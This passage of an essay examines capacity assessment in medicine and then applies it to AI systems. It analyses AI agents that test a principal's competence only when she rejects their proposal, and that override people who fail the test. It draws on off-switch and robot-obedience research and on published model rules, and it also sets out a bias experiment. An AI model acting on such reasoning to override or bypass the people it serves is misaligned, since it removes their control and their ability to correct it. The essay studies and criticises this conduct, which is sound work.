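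A hospital could apply the same idea to amputations, first courses of chemotherapy and moves into nursing homes. It would then assess both women with gangrenous feet, the one who signed the form and the one who refused. Fassassi and colleagues note that doctors can hardly assess someone's capacity before she faces a particular choice, and this approach avoids that difficulty. It also fits den Hartogh's view that risk belongs to the whole choice, whichever option the patient picks. But somebody has to draw up the list of decisions, and incapable patients who agree to anything not on it will still go unnoticed.

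### Better instruments

Once something has prompted an assessment, the doctor needs a test she can give at the bedside. The 2011 review compared nine instruments with a reference assessment and found only three that were both easy to use and reasonably accurate. It recommended the Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE), which is free, comes with a training module, and had been through the largest validation study.

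Edward Etchells and colleagues in Toronto tested the Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE) in 1999. The assessor uses the patient's own decision to check whether she understands her illness, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, the option of refusing, and the likely results of accepting or refusing. The assessor also considers whether depression or psychosis is affecting her choice. These questions work just as well for a patient who has agreed as for one who hasn't. A patient who has simply gone along with her doctor may well fail the question about whether she could refuse.

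The review gives the ACE a likelihood ratio of 8.5 when it indicates incapacity (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 19) and 0.21 when it indicates capacity (0.11 to 0.41). Sensitivity and specificity follow from these two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}} = 8.5 \qquad \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}} = 0.21$$

The sensitivity of the Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE) works out to about 81%, and its specificity to about 90%. On a ward where 26% of patients lack capacity, a patient who fails the ACE has a 75% chance of lacking capacity, and a patient who passes has a 7% chance of lacking it.

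Clinicians' own judgments of incapacity were almost as trustworthy as those made with the Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE), with a likelihood ratio of 7.9. The ACE does much better on patients clinicians consider capable. When a clinician believes or assumes that a patient has capacity, the chance that she lacks it falls only from 26% to 18%. Part of the ACE's advantage may come simply from asking the questions.

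The Hopkins Competency Assessment Test appears far better, with a ratio of 54, but the confidence interval runs from 3.5 to 846. The third instrument, the Understanding Treatment Disclosure, performed about as well as the ACE.

A hospital can also choose a poor test. The hospital in Lausanne recommended the Silberfeld questionnaire, which takes 30 to 45 minutes and asks nine questions about each of two invented cases and then about the patient's own situation. It identified five of the 14 incapable patients and wrongly classed 12 capable ones as incapable. The residents also identified five of the 14 but wrongly doubted only five capable patients, so the hospital would have done better to rely on their judgement.

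### Training

*Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* describes a 2025 survey of residents in three American training programmes, two in family medicine and one in internal medicine. Of the 83 residents, 71 replied. These doctors needed more training, as 58% assessed capacity at least once a week but 44% had never been trained to do it. The researchers used the replies to design a one-hour, case-based session covering the four abilities, the reasons for starting an assessment, Tennessee law, documentation and several instruments, including the ACE.

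The residents attended the session six months after the first survey. One programme had withdrawn by then, and 40 of the remaining 63 residents completed a second survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating of their own knowledge rose from 2.17 to 4.78. Confidence rose from 3.28 to 4.62, and skill in documentation from 3.00 to 4.68.

These gains are very large, but they are in residents' ratings of themselves. An average of 4.78 means that at least 31 of the 40 gave their knowledge the highest possible mark, and it is hard to believe they learned that much about any subject in a single hour. There was no control group, and because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not compare each resident's answers before and after. Residents who disliked the session may also have skipped the second survey, but that can't account for the whole rise. Even if all 23 who did not reply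 had still rated their knowledge at the old average of 2.17, the new average would have been about 3.8.

The researchers didn't test whether the residents judged patients more accurately or assessed more of those who consented. At King's, Spencer and colleagues compared doctors' notes from before and after training and found no lasting improvement. But Marson's doctors agreed with one another more often when they applied specific legal standards, so training may help assessors be more consistent. A doctor who is confident in her skills but still thinks only refusals need checking will leave just as many consenting patients unassessed.

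### Asking whether agreement would have raised the same doubt

A much easier remedy is for assessors to ask themselves, "Would I doubt this patient's capacity if she had agreed?" The surgeon whose patient refuses an amputation may decide that he would, because she has become more confused over the past year. Her confusion gives him a reason to assess her that does not depend on the refusal, and it applies equally to the forgetful woman who signed the form. If the refusal is his only reason for doubt, he is treating disagreement as evidence of incapacity.

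The surgeon might still be right to arrange an assessment. In acute psychosis, a refusal can be fairly strong evidence of incapacity, so it may justify checking a patient who would otherwise have raised no concern. By the end of the interview, he has heard her reasons, and the refusal itself should add little. It is then more useful for him to ask whether he would have accepted the same answers from a patient who agreed. If so, he should not judge them inadequate because she refused.

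The question does not help patients who agree, because the doctor has no doubts about them to examine. For them, he would need to ask, "If she had refused with this little understanding, would I have accepted her decision?" But he has to remember to ask this about people who seem to present no problem.

No well-known study has tested such a question on people assessing capacity. The nearest evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published in 1984. They gave students with firm views on capital punishment two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students tended to think the study supporting their own side was better done. Telling them to be objective and unbiased made little difference, but the bias largely disappeared when they were told to ask at each step whether they would have judged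 the study the same way had it reached the opposite result.

A student rating a piece of research has much less at stake than a surgeon whose patient may die, so the effect might not carry over to clinicians. Researchers could test this by adding the reversal question to the experiment suggested earlier, which uses one filmed interview with two endings. Half of the clinicians who watch each version would answer the question before giving a verdict. If the question works, refusal should affect their verdicts less than it affects those of the other half.

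### Testing everyone

A hospital could avoid having to choose whom to assess by testing every patient. Suppose that 300 of its 1,000 patients lack capacity and that the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%:

| | Lack capacity | Have capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the test | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Pass the test | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The test finds 270 of the 300 incapable patients and wrongly classes 70 capable patients as incapable. Based on the pooled figures from the 2011 review, clinicians using their own judgment would recognise about 126 of the 300 incapable patients and wrongly doubt about 37 of the 700 capable ones. Testing everyone would find 144 more incapable patients and cast doubt on 33 more capable ones. A test with the ACE's estimated accuracy would find about 243 incapable patients and wrongly fail about 67 capable ones.

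At 15 minutes each, 1,000 tests would take 250 hours. Someone would then have to look again at the 340 patients who failed.

The balance is much worse where incapacity is rare. Among 1,000 healthy older people, of whom 28 lack capacity, the same test would find 25 of the 28 and wrongly fail 97 capable people. About four out of five people who failed would be capable of deciding. So even if testing everyone makes sense on a medical ward, it would be a bad policy at a family doctor's practice.

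Den Hartogh objects that examining every patient is more paternalistic than examining only those who refuse. Most of the 700 capable patients have given no reason to doubt their capacity, yet they would have to pass a test before a doctor acted on their consent. This is hard to reconcile with a presumption of capacity. Worse, the 70 capable patients who failed the test could lose their authority over their own treatment, even though they had agreed to it.

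They would lose it only if the hospital treated a failed test as final. It could instead help the patient and then reassess her. *Decision-making capacity in adults* recommends making sure the patient can hear and see, finding an interpreter or speech therapist, breaking the information into smaller pieces, using pictures, and postponing the decision if treatment might restore her capacity.

Suppose the patients who failed then have a fuller assessment, again with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test. Of the 70 capable patients who failed, 63 would now pass, leaving seven wrongly judged incapable. But 27 of the 270 incapable patients who failed would also pass, and with the 30 who passed the first test, the hospital would miss 57 in all. In reality the mistakes would overlap more, because a patient who is deaf or afraid of doctors may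 do badly both times unless somebody deals with the problem in between.

This answers the worst part of den Hartogh's objection, but 63 capable patients would still have to have a second assessment before they got the treatment they had accepted, and some would find it humiliating. Much depends on how doctors ask. A surgeon can ask every patient to explain in their own words what the operation involves and what would happen without it. This takes a minute or two, checks the surgeon's explanation as well as the patient's understanding, and singles nobody out. It would not catch every problem with appreciation or reasoning, but a poor answer would give the surgeon a reason to look further, whether the patient had agreed or refused.

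A hospital that only wants to know how many incapable patients it is missing can test a random sample. For *Who Has the Ability to Consent?* (2020), researchers gave the ACE, the MMSE and a standard consent form to randomly chosen patients in an inner-city emergency department, and compared the results with what staff believed about the patients' capacity.

### Legal protection for people who comply

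*Zinermon v. Burch* (1990) is the leading US case on what happens when an institution mistakes an incapable person's compliance for consent. Darrell Burch signed forms admitting himself voluntarily to a Florida psychiatric hospital. According to his complaint, he was hallucinating and confused at the time, and had earlier believed he was in heaven. He stayed about five months without a hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could sue the hospital's staff. It reasoned that Florida could have foreseen that some people in need of psychiatric care would be unable to give informed consent, but had no procedure for identifying them. The court was deciding only whether his claim could go ahead, so it did not say how hospitals should check patients' capacity.

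The European equivalent, *HL v United Kingdom* (2004), is usually called the Bournewood case, after the hospital. HL was an autistic man who could not speak. Staff took him to the hospital after he became agitated at a day centre, and kept him there as an informal patient because he didn't try to leave. The European Court of Human Rights held that admitting a compliant adult without capacity in this way breached Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects liberty (summarised in Byrne, 2016, *Capacity, consent, compulsion and human rights in the psychiatric ward*).

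Byrne, a barrister, also describes a client's relative, "Patient X", whose case shows the risk of treating a patient as voluntary without checking his capacity. He had a degenerative brain disease that made swallowing difficult, and doctors had detained him for 28 days after a psychotic episode. When the detention order ran out, a doctor told him he was now a voluntary patient. The hospital had not investigated his capacity, and the medical evidence suggests he still lacked it. Staff reduced his one-to-one supervision. He later choked to death on food while eating alone, although Byrne expects the two sides to dispute whether the change of status caused his death.

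After the Bournewood case, Parliament created the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards for hospitals and care homes in England and Wales. According to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people*, they give a person two independent assessors, a representative and a route to court. But they cover only people who are deprived of their liberty, so who gets these protections depends heavily on how that phrase is defined.

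In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court defined deprivation of liberty broadly. Anyone who lacked capacity to decide where to live was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave, whether or not she objected. The test therefore triggered checks on agreement as well as refusal across a whole country.

Checking everyone led to a backlog. Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling* reports that it built up as referrals rose roughly 24-fold, from about 13,700 to 332,455 a year. People in the backlog had a right to an independent check but had not yet received one.

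The test came back to the UK Supreme Court because Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to issue a new code of practice. Under the code, people who lacked capacity could still consent to their living arrangements by expressing wishes and feelings that went beyond "mere acquiescence". The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked whether this would be compatible with Article 5. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), all seven justices held that it would, and they overruled *Cheshire West*.

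Courts must now weigh many factors, including the type and duration of the restrictions, their purpose and their effect on the person. Under the ruling, someone without legal capacity can still give valid consent to confinement if she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know, and to communicate, whether she is happy with them. Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. If she is capable of objecting and doesn't, that counts against the view that she is confined at all, so her silence may weigh against protection even when it doesn't amount to consent.

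The ruling concerns confinement, so it doesn't allow an incapable patient to authorise her own operation. Under it, the same basic awareness is enough to give consent or to withhold it. In a hospital, a refusal often leads someone to question the patient's capacity, whereas under this ruling an objection leads someone to question the arrangements, which is much better for the person objecting. But in both settings, people who comply without objecting are less likely to get an independent check.

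Cases since June show how much an objection can matter. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports that Judge Hilder said a woman known as BW was objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed, and called her situation "the very exemplar" of why the state must provide safeguards. In the same group's *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026), a person's objections to a curfew helped to show a deprivation of liberty.

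Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) describes a hospital case from November about AB, a pregnant girl of 17 with a severe learning disability. Doctors planned a caesarean under sedation. The judge, Victoria Butler-Cole, would not interpret AB's responses as a preference for the operation. She could safely conclude only that AB had not yet objected and had very little understanding of what the operation involved. She said that using sedation to get round a strong objection might well have deprived AB of her liberty. She did not see the planned sedation that way, because its purpose was to spare AB distress at the unfamiliar surroundings.

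To guard against a careless reading of the ruling, the Department of Health and Social Care warns in its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), that compliance is not automatically consent. It says staff should ask how they know what the person "actually understands and wants", and consider whether sedation, fear, pressure or a wish not to be a burden is keeping her quiet. They should refer doubtful cases to the local authority or the court. This is sensible advice, but staff who mistake resignation for contentment will have no doubts and so will not refer the case.

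Arguments for the new approach are that it gives weight to what people without capacity say about their own lives, and that it may spare a contented person repeated assessments she doesn't want or need. The department also expects far fewer authorisations in the long term, which could free assessors to see people who are objecting. But three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The justices acknowledged how hard it can be to tell whether a disabled person agrees, in a passage quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*. 39 Essex Chambers notes that nobody can appeal the ruling to the European Court of Human Rights, because it did not decide any individual's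 rights.

In 2019 Parliament passed the Liberty Protection Safeguards to replace the present safeguards. The government meant to introduce them in 2020 but postponed them several times. Browne Jacobson's *Liberty Protection Safeguards 2026 consultation announced* reports that in October 2025 the government promised a consultation for the first half of 2026. In June 2026 the consultation was still only "expected in 2026", according to BIHR's *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies*. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Liberty Protection Safeguards resources* says that even once the government moves ahead, there is likely to be a considerable wait before the new safeguards take full effect. They too would cover only people deprived of their liberty, so the 2026 ruling has probably reduced the number of compliant people they could protect.

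## AI systems that doubt people's competence only when they disagree

AI systems now book travel, move money and change software for their principals, the people whose instructions they should follow and who can approve or reject their proposals. A system defers when it follows a principal's decision even though its own calculations favoured another option. Hardly anyone wants a system to defer in every case, since a principal may be delirious or a young child, so a designer might have it defer only to competent principals. But if the system checks competence only when someone rejects its proposal, it will treat people much as hospitals treat patients, who seldom have their capacity assessed unless they refuse treatment.

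### Deferring to people who already agree

Such a rule works in three steps:

1. The system proposes an action. If the principal approves, it goes ahead, as it would have done anyway.
2. If she rejects the proposal, the system checks whether she is competent.
3. If she passes, the system drops the proposal. If she fails, it goes ahead without her agreement.

Her answer therefore changes what happens only if she both rejects the proposal and passes the check:

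$$P(\text{her answer matters}) = P(\text{rejects}) \times P(\text{passes}\mid\text{rejects})$$

An AI system that tests people's competence only when they reject its proposal will defer to everybody if they all pass, and will follow people only when they already agree with it if they all fail. The same system makes the proposal and judges the test, and it may rate a person's reasons lower because they lead to a conclusion it has already calculated to be wrong. If it does, the test will be hardest to pass when the system is most confident, including when its confidence is misplaced.

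In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, competent people make 900 and reject the system's proposal 10% of the time. Confused people make the other 100 and reject it 20% of the time. The competence check wrongly fails 20% of competent people and catches 70% of confused ones.

| | Competent | Confused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, so no check | 810 | 80 | 890 |
| Reject and pass | 72 | 6 | 78 |
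| Reject and fail, so the system overrides them | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The system does what people tell it in 968 of the 1,000 cases, but a system that ignored everyone would still have matched their wishes in the 890 where they agreed with it. Only the 110 rejections test whether the system defers, and it does so in 78 of them (71%).

More than half of the people the system overrides are competent. Confused people are much more likely to fail its check, but only 20 of them rejected a proposal, compared with 90 competent people. The system also identifies just 14 of the 100 decisions made by confused people, because 80 were approvals, which it never examined.

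The check in this example is no harsher on people who reject proposals than it would have been on people who approve them. The imbalance arises entirely because the system checks only people who reject them. If the check were also harsher on dissent, and failed 60% of the competent people who rejected proposals, the system would override 54 of them and accept the rejection in only 42 of the 110 cases.

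It may seem that an imperfect check is at least better than none, but that depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose that competent people reject exactly those proposals that are wrong for them, so that 10% of proposals are wrong, and that confused people's answers have nothing to do with whether a proposal is right:

| What the system does | Wrong outcomes per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| Ignores every rejection | 100 |
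| Checks people who reject, and overrides those who fail | 33 |
| Does what everyone says | 26 |

Here the check does more harm than good. It overrides confused people's refusals of about 13 good proposals, but it also imposes 18 bad proposals on competent people and one or two on confused people. It would do better than simply obeying people only if it failed fewer than about 12% of those who are competent.

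These assumptions overstate how often competent people are right, and they count every wrong outcome equally. If failing to carry out a good proposal is more than about one and a half times as bad as carrying out a bad one, the check gives better results overall. That could well be true when the proposal is to call an ambulance, but probably not when it is to sell someone's shares.

The problem would not show up in the system's own records. Of the people who approved a proposal, 9% were confused, compared with 18% of those who rejected one, but all 32 people who failed had rejected one. A developer who trained the next version on those records would teach it that people who approve are never confused. Hospital records have the same verification bias if doctors assess only patients who refuse.

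### When a machine has reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine that aims to benefit someone has a reason to let her stop it. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain how much she would gain or lose from the action.

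Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the model with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the model's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, and Alice approves only when she would benefit, there is a 60% chance of a booking worth 30 on average and a 40% chance of no booking, worth zero, so asking is worth 18 on average.

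If the human always chooses what is best for her, asking her first is never worse than acting without asking, however confident the robot is. Suppose the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she would like it. Asking still has the higher expected value, but only by 40.5 to 40.

That small advantage can easily disappear when people make mistakes. If the robot's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

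$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures its uncertainty about it. Pr(C) is the chance that the human will overrule the robot's best guess, and the term in π measures how strongly her permission depends on the action's actual value to her. The robot gains less from waiting if it is more certain of what she wants, or if her choices depend less on what is good for her.

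Sometimes this is plainly the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They add that this argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. It also matters that the designer has good reason to doubt the toddler's judgment before the child touches anything.

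Neth considers what happens when the human's answer is misleading with a small probability ε. Confusion is one possible cause, but Neth's own examples are a noisy channel, lying, self-deception and strategic behaviour. If Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, the value of asking and doing what she says becomes

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

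Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob does better by not deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2%. For the less confident Rob, whose estimate ran from −40 to 60, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε and booking without asking is worth 10, so he should defer until about 31% of Alice's answers are misleading. If 5% of her answers were misleading, she would have the final say with the less confident Rob but not with the more confident one, though she is equally competent in both cases.

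With ε at 2%, a rejection would leave an 84% chance that Alice really doesn't want the hotel. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose freely, it would book anyway, because a welcome booking gains 45 on average and an unwelcome one loses only 5. As Neth points out, a machine can value listening to people without deferring to them. It can also override someone without concluding that she is probably mistaken.

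Alice's approvals are misleading just as often as her rejections, but they never give Rob a reason to hesitate. The chance that she doesn't want the hotel after approving it is about 0.2%, while the chance that she does want it after rejecting it is about 16%. Even a machine with no stake in being right would have more reason to check her rejections, just as a doctor may have reason to arrange an assessment for a patient who refuses.

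This defence of checking rejections depends on Rob's starting estimate of 90% being reasonable. A system with a strange starting estimate could follow the same reasoning and dismiss sensible objections. Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the off-switch model, which was to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly in advance. If the system defers only when its starting estimates are reasonable, designers have to get those estimates right instead.

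### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues against obeying every order. In its setup, a human who sometimes chooses badly gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot uses them to infer what she wants. If the robot's model of her is correct, the best such robot always does at least as well as one that simply obeys, and it does better unless she is perfectly rational. The worse her orders are, the more it eventually gains by departing from them.

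But the robot also obeys less as it learns. Eventually it follows an order only when its own calculation already agrees that the order is the best action. This is harmless in the model, because by then the robot knows what she wants.

A robot with a mistaken model of what a person wants can do worse than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues simulated choices among ten actions that differed on ten features. When the robot's model left out some of the features that mattered to the human, it disobeyed too often, and the human could have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

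Rob might make the first kind of mistake if its model covered only price, location and ratings. Suppose Alice rejects a cheap, central, well-reviewed hotel because it has no lift. The model doesn't include lifts, so her refusal looks like an error of judgment. A competence check using the same model would repeat the mistake.

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to test its own model of a human's preferences. One version of their robot assumes whatever preferences would make the human's orders most likely. Some set of preferences can nearly always explain a single order, so this robot should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something. The robot therefore obeys during a trial period, ten orders long in the simulation, and records how often it would have agreed with a first order. If it would have agreed too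 rarely, it keeps obeying after the trial.

In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. When it can't explain a disagreement, it checks whether it could be wrong before considering whether the human is. Similarly, a hospital that found many patients refusing the same treatment could look first at the treatment and how doctors explain it.

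In this model, the robot that assumes the most likely preferences also acts the same way however rational it takes the human to be, so a low estimate of her rationality can't make it disobey. But a wrong estimate can change what the theoretically optimal robot does. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but for now they should err on the side of obedience.

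A robot that suspects a mistake could also ask again before acting. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) analyses a robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. Because its model allows for human error, this robot has a reason to ask for confirmation. It also has a reason to commit in advance to how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. If a system had to commit to whom it would check, and how strictly, before hearing anyone's answer, it couldn't raise the standard for those who disagreed.

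### What developers tell their models to do

The rules developers publish mostly discourage a model from overriding people because it thinks it knows better. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. The document also lists condescension about users' ability to make informed decisions among the behaviours to avoid.

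The constitution is stricter when the people involved oversee AI systems. Claude should not undermine their ability to stop it "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", because flawed training may have given it mistaken views. That instruction directly addresses Neth's problem, since a confident starting estimate would no longer override the human's veto.

Askell and Carlsmith say that this doesn't mean blind obedience, because Claude may openly refuse to take part in something it objects to. Refusing to help someone is much less drastic than overriding her, because she can still act for herself or find help elsewhere. Similarly, declining to perform an operation that a patient wants is very different from operating on her against her will.

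OpenAI relies more on ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that instructions may come from the company, developers who build on its models, or users, and that a "chain of command" determines which take priority. Neither developers nor users can override certain safety rules. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people.

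OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone wouldn't enable a model to work all this out for itself. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but it doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. The company adds that a model rarely knows a user's full situation. This is also a good reason for caution in judging a user's competence, because an answer that looks confused in a short conversation may make sense to someone who knows the person's circumstances.

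Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. It covers the company's in-house models, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide model development from 2027, and that its aim is for people to keep meaningful control over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. That aim is too general to settle what a model should do when one user rejects its proposal.

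Anthropic and OpenAI reach similar conclusions about how a model should handle disagreement. Anthropic gives reasons and relies on judgment within limits, while OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions. Under either approach, if a user rejects a proposal and the model goes ahead anyway because the user's reasons seem poor, it is normally breaking the rules. But the companies' documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its specification.

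Respecting people's decisions also does nothing for the 80 confused people in the example who approved, because a model could obey every refusal without ever noticing them. Some of the published rules could help, because they don't depend on the user's answer. Anthropic asks Claude to pay attention to users' long-term wellbeing, and OpenAI has extra safeguards for users under 18, which apply whether or not they agree with the model. Other rules discourage checking. For example, Anthropic's list of behaviours to avoid includes checking in more than necessary on simple tasks. That is sensible when a user wants a file renamed, but it would be a poor reason for not noticing that a user had misunderstood a large payment.

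### How to test language models for the bias

A language model could learn to doubt people's competence only when they disagree, even if nobody designed it to. Models learn from human writing, and human assessors may themselves judge people partly by whether they agree. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) found that models can share a different weakness with clinicians. The study compared how seven language models, 18 physicians and 17 psychologists judged patients with neurodevelopmental disorders. Among both the models and the clinicians, ratings of how well a patient functioned were not significantly associated with decisions about whether the patient was eligible for support.

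The models also scored higher than the clinicians on self-reported intellectual humility (an average of 41, compared with 29), but these scores were unrelated to how consistent the decisions were. A developer therefore can't rule out bias by asking a model whether it is open to being wrong. However, the study was about eligibility for support and did not vary whether patients agreed with advice. The reasons to expect a bias against people who disagree still come largely from the analogy with clinicians and the theory of deference.

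A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could write conversations in which Maria has to choose between a fixed-rate and a variable-rate mortgage. She explains what she understands about each, with one or two small mistakes, and picks the fixed rate. The model has already recommended the fixed rate in half of the conversations and the variable rate in the other half. It then judges whether Maria understands enough to decide.

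Maria's choice and explanation would be identical in both versions, so any consistent difference in the verdicts would have to come from whether she had agreed with the advice. This isolates the effect of agreement better than filming a patient who accepts treatment in one version and refuses it in the other, because there the patient's choice also changes. The two mortgages would need to be about equally suitable for Maria, because otherwise going against good advice could be evidence that she had misunderstood.

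If the model doubted Maria's competence more when she disagreed, researchers could attribute the same recommendation to another adviser. If the difference disappeared, the model would seem to be defending its own advice. If it remained, the model would be suspicious of people who reject anyone's advice. A third version, in which Maria agrees but is obviously confused, would show whether her agreement stops the model from detecting her confusion.

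About 200 different cases in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in doubt from 10% to 20%. Running one case 200 times would not be enough, because the result might depend on a detail of Maria's story. Researchers should also give the model the power to act, and record whether it goes ahead, asks again or contacts somebody else. Wodziński and colleagues found that decisions about patients can be inconsistent with descriptions of them, so a model might call Maria competent and still ignore her decision.

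### Why this is different from sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It looks like the opposite problem, since a sycophantic system gives way too easily and one that doubts people who disagree gives way too little. Suppose a model gives Maria good advice to take the variable rate, and she says she prefers the fixed rate. A sycophantic model might abandon its advice, while a model that doubts people who disagree would keep it and question her judgment.

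The same system could both flatter users and doubt their competence when they disagree, because flattery affects what it says about mortgages, while doubt affects what it concludes about Maria. It might flatter users in conversation but override them when it carries out a task. Both tendencies also leave confused people unchallenged when they agree with the system. If Maria proposes a foolish plan and the model praises it, there is no disagreement to trigger a check of her competence.

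Training a model to resist one of these faults could make the other worse. If developers reward a model for standing firm when users object, it may learn that objections are usually mistaken. Rewarding it for giving way may instead lead it to drop sound warnings. The approach in Anthropic's example of the software bug avoids both problems by separating the advice from the decision. Claude can keep saying that the user's approach is a bad idea while carrying it out.

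### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

If a surgeon wrongly decides that a woman lacks the capacity to refuse an amputation, a relative may object, a psychiatrist may give a second opinion, or a judge may rule on the case. These safeguards often fail, but an AI system could act before anyone had a chance to use them. Within seconds, it could propose an action, decide that the person who rejects it is incompetent, and carry it out without anyone else knowing there was a dispute.

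A second opinion from another copy of the same model would probably add little, because the two copies are likely to share the same gaps. If Alice's reason for rejecting the hotel was missing from one, it would be missing from the other. Two doctors often disagree about a borderline patient, and their disagreement can at least alert someone to the problem. Copies of the same model may also serve millions of people, so a small bias would affect many more people than one strict doctor could.

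In other respects, an AI system should be easier to correct than a human assessor. It can record every check in full, whereas the notes of many capacity assessments at King's didn't record how the assessor reached a verdict. It can also easily ask people to explain a decision back in their own words, and do so as often when they approve as when they reject.

An AI system may also know far more than its principal, perhaps by a wider margin than any doctor has over a patient. If a system is nearly always right about drug interactions, a user who disagrees with its warning that two medicines are dangerous together is very probably wrong, and the system can reasonably give her objection little weight as evidence about chemistry. But she can be wrong about a fact and still be able to decide, and explaining the danger may be enough to change her mind. Her main advantage is that she knows her own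 situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knew exactly what someone wanted could make a disastrous choice if it lacked a crucial fact which that person knew.

A large gap in knowledge also makes approval less useful as protection against the system's mistakes, because someone who can't follow a proposal can't spot what is wrong with it. As the system becomes more capable, there is more reason to check that people understand what they are approving.

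Approving an AI system's proposal is also often riskier than rejecting it. In medicine, doctors usually fear refusal, because an untreated patient may die. But when someone rejects an AI system's proposal, usually nothing happens and she can change her mind later, while approval can set off something irreversible. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Even on Buchanan and Brock's view that riskier choices require more ability, people would need more ability to approve that plan than to reject it.

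There are exceptions, such as a car on a motorway, where suddenly stopping could be the most dangerous choice. For most other tasks, it would make sense for the system to check people's understanding before any irreversible action, whatever they answered, and refer anyone who fails the check to another person. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 decisions in the example are irreversible, with the same mix of competent and confused people. The check would refer 18 competent people and seven confused ones. The 18 would lose some time, but the system would not override any of them on its own authority.
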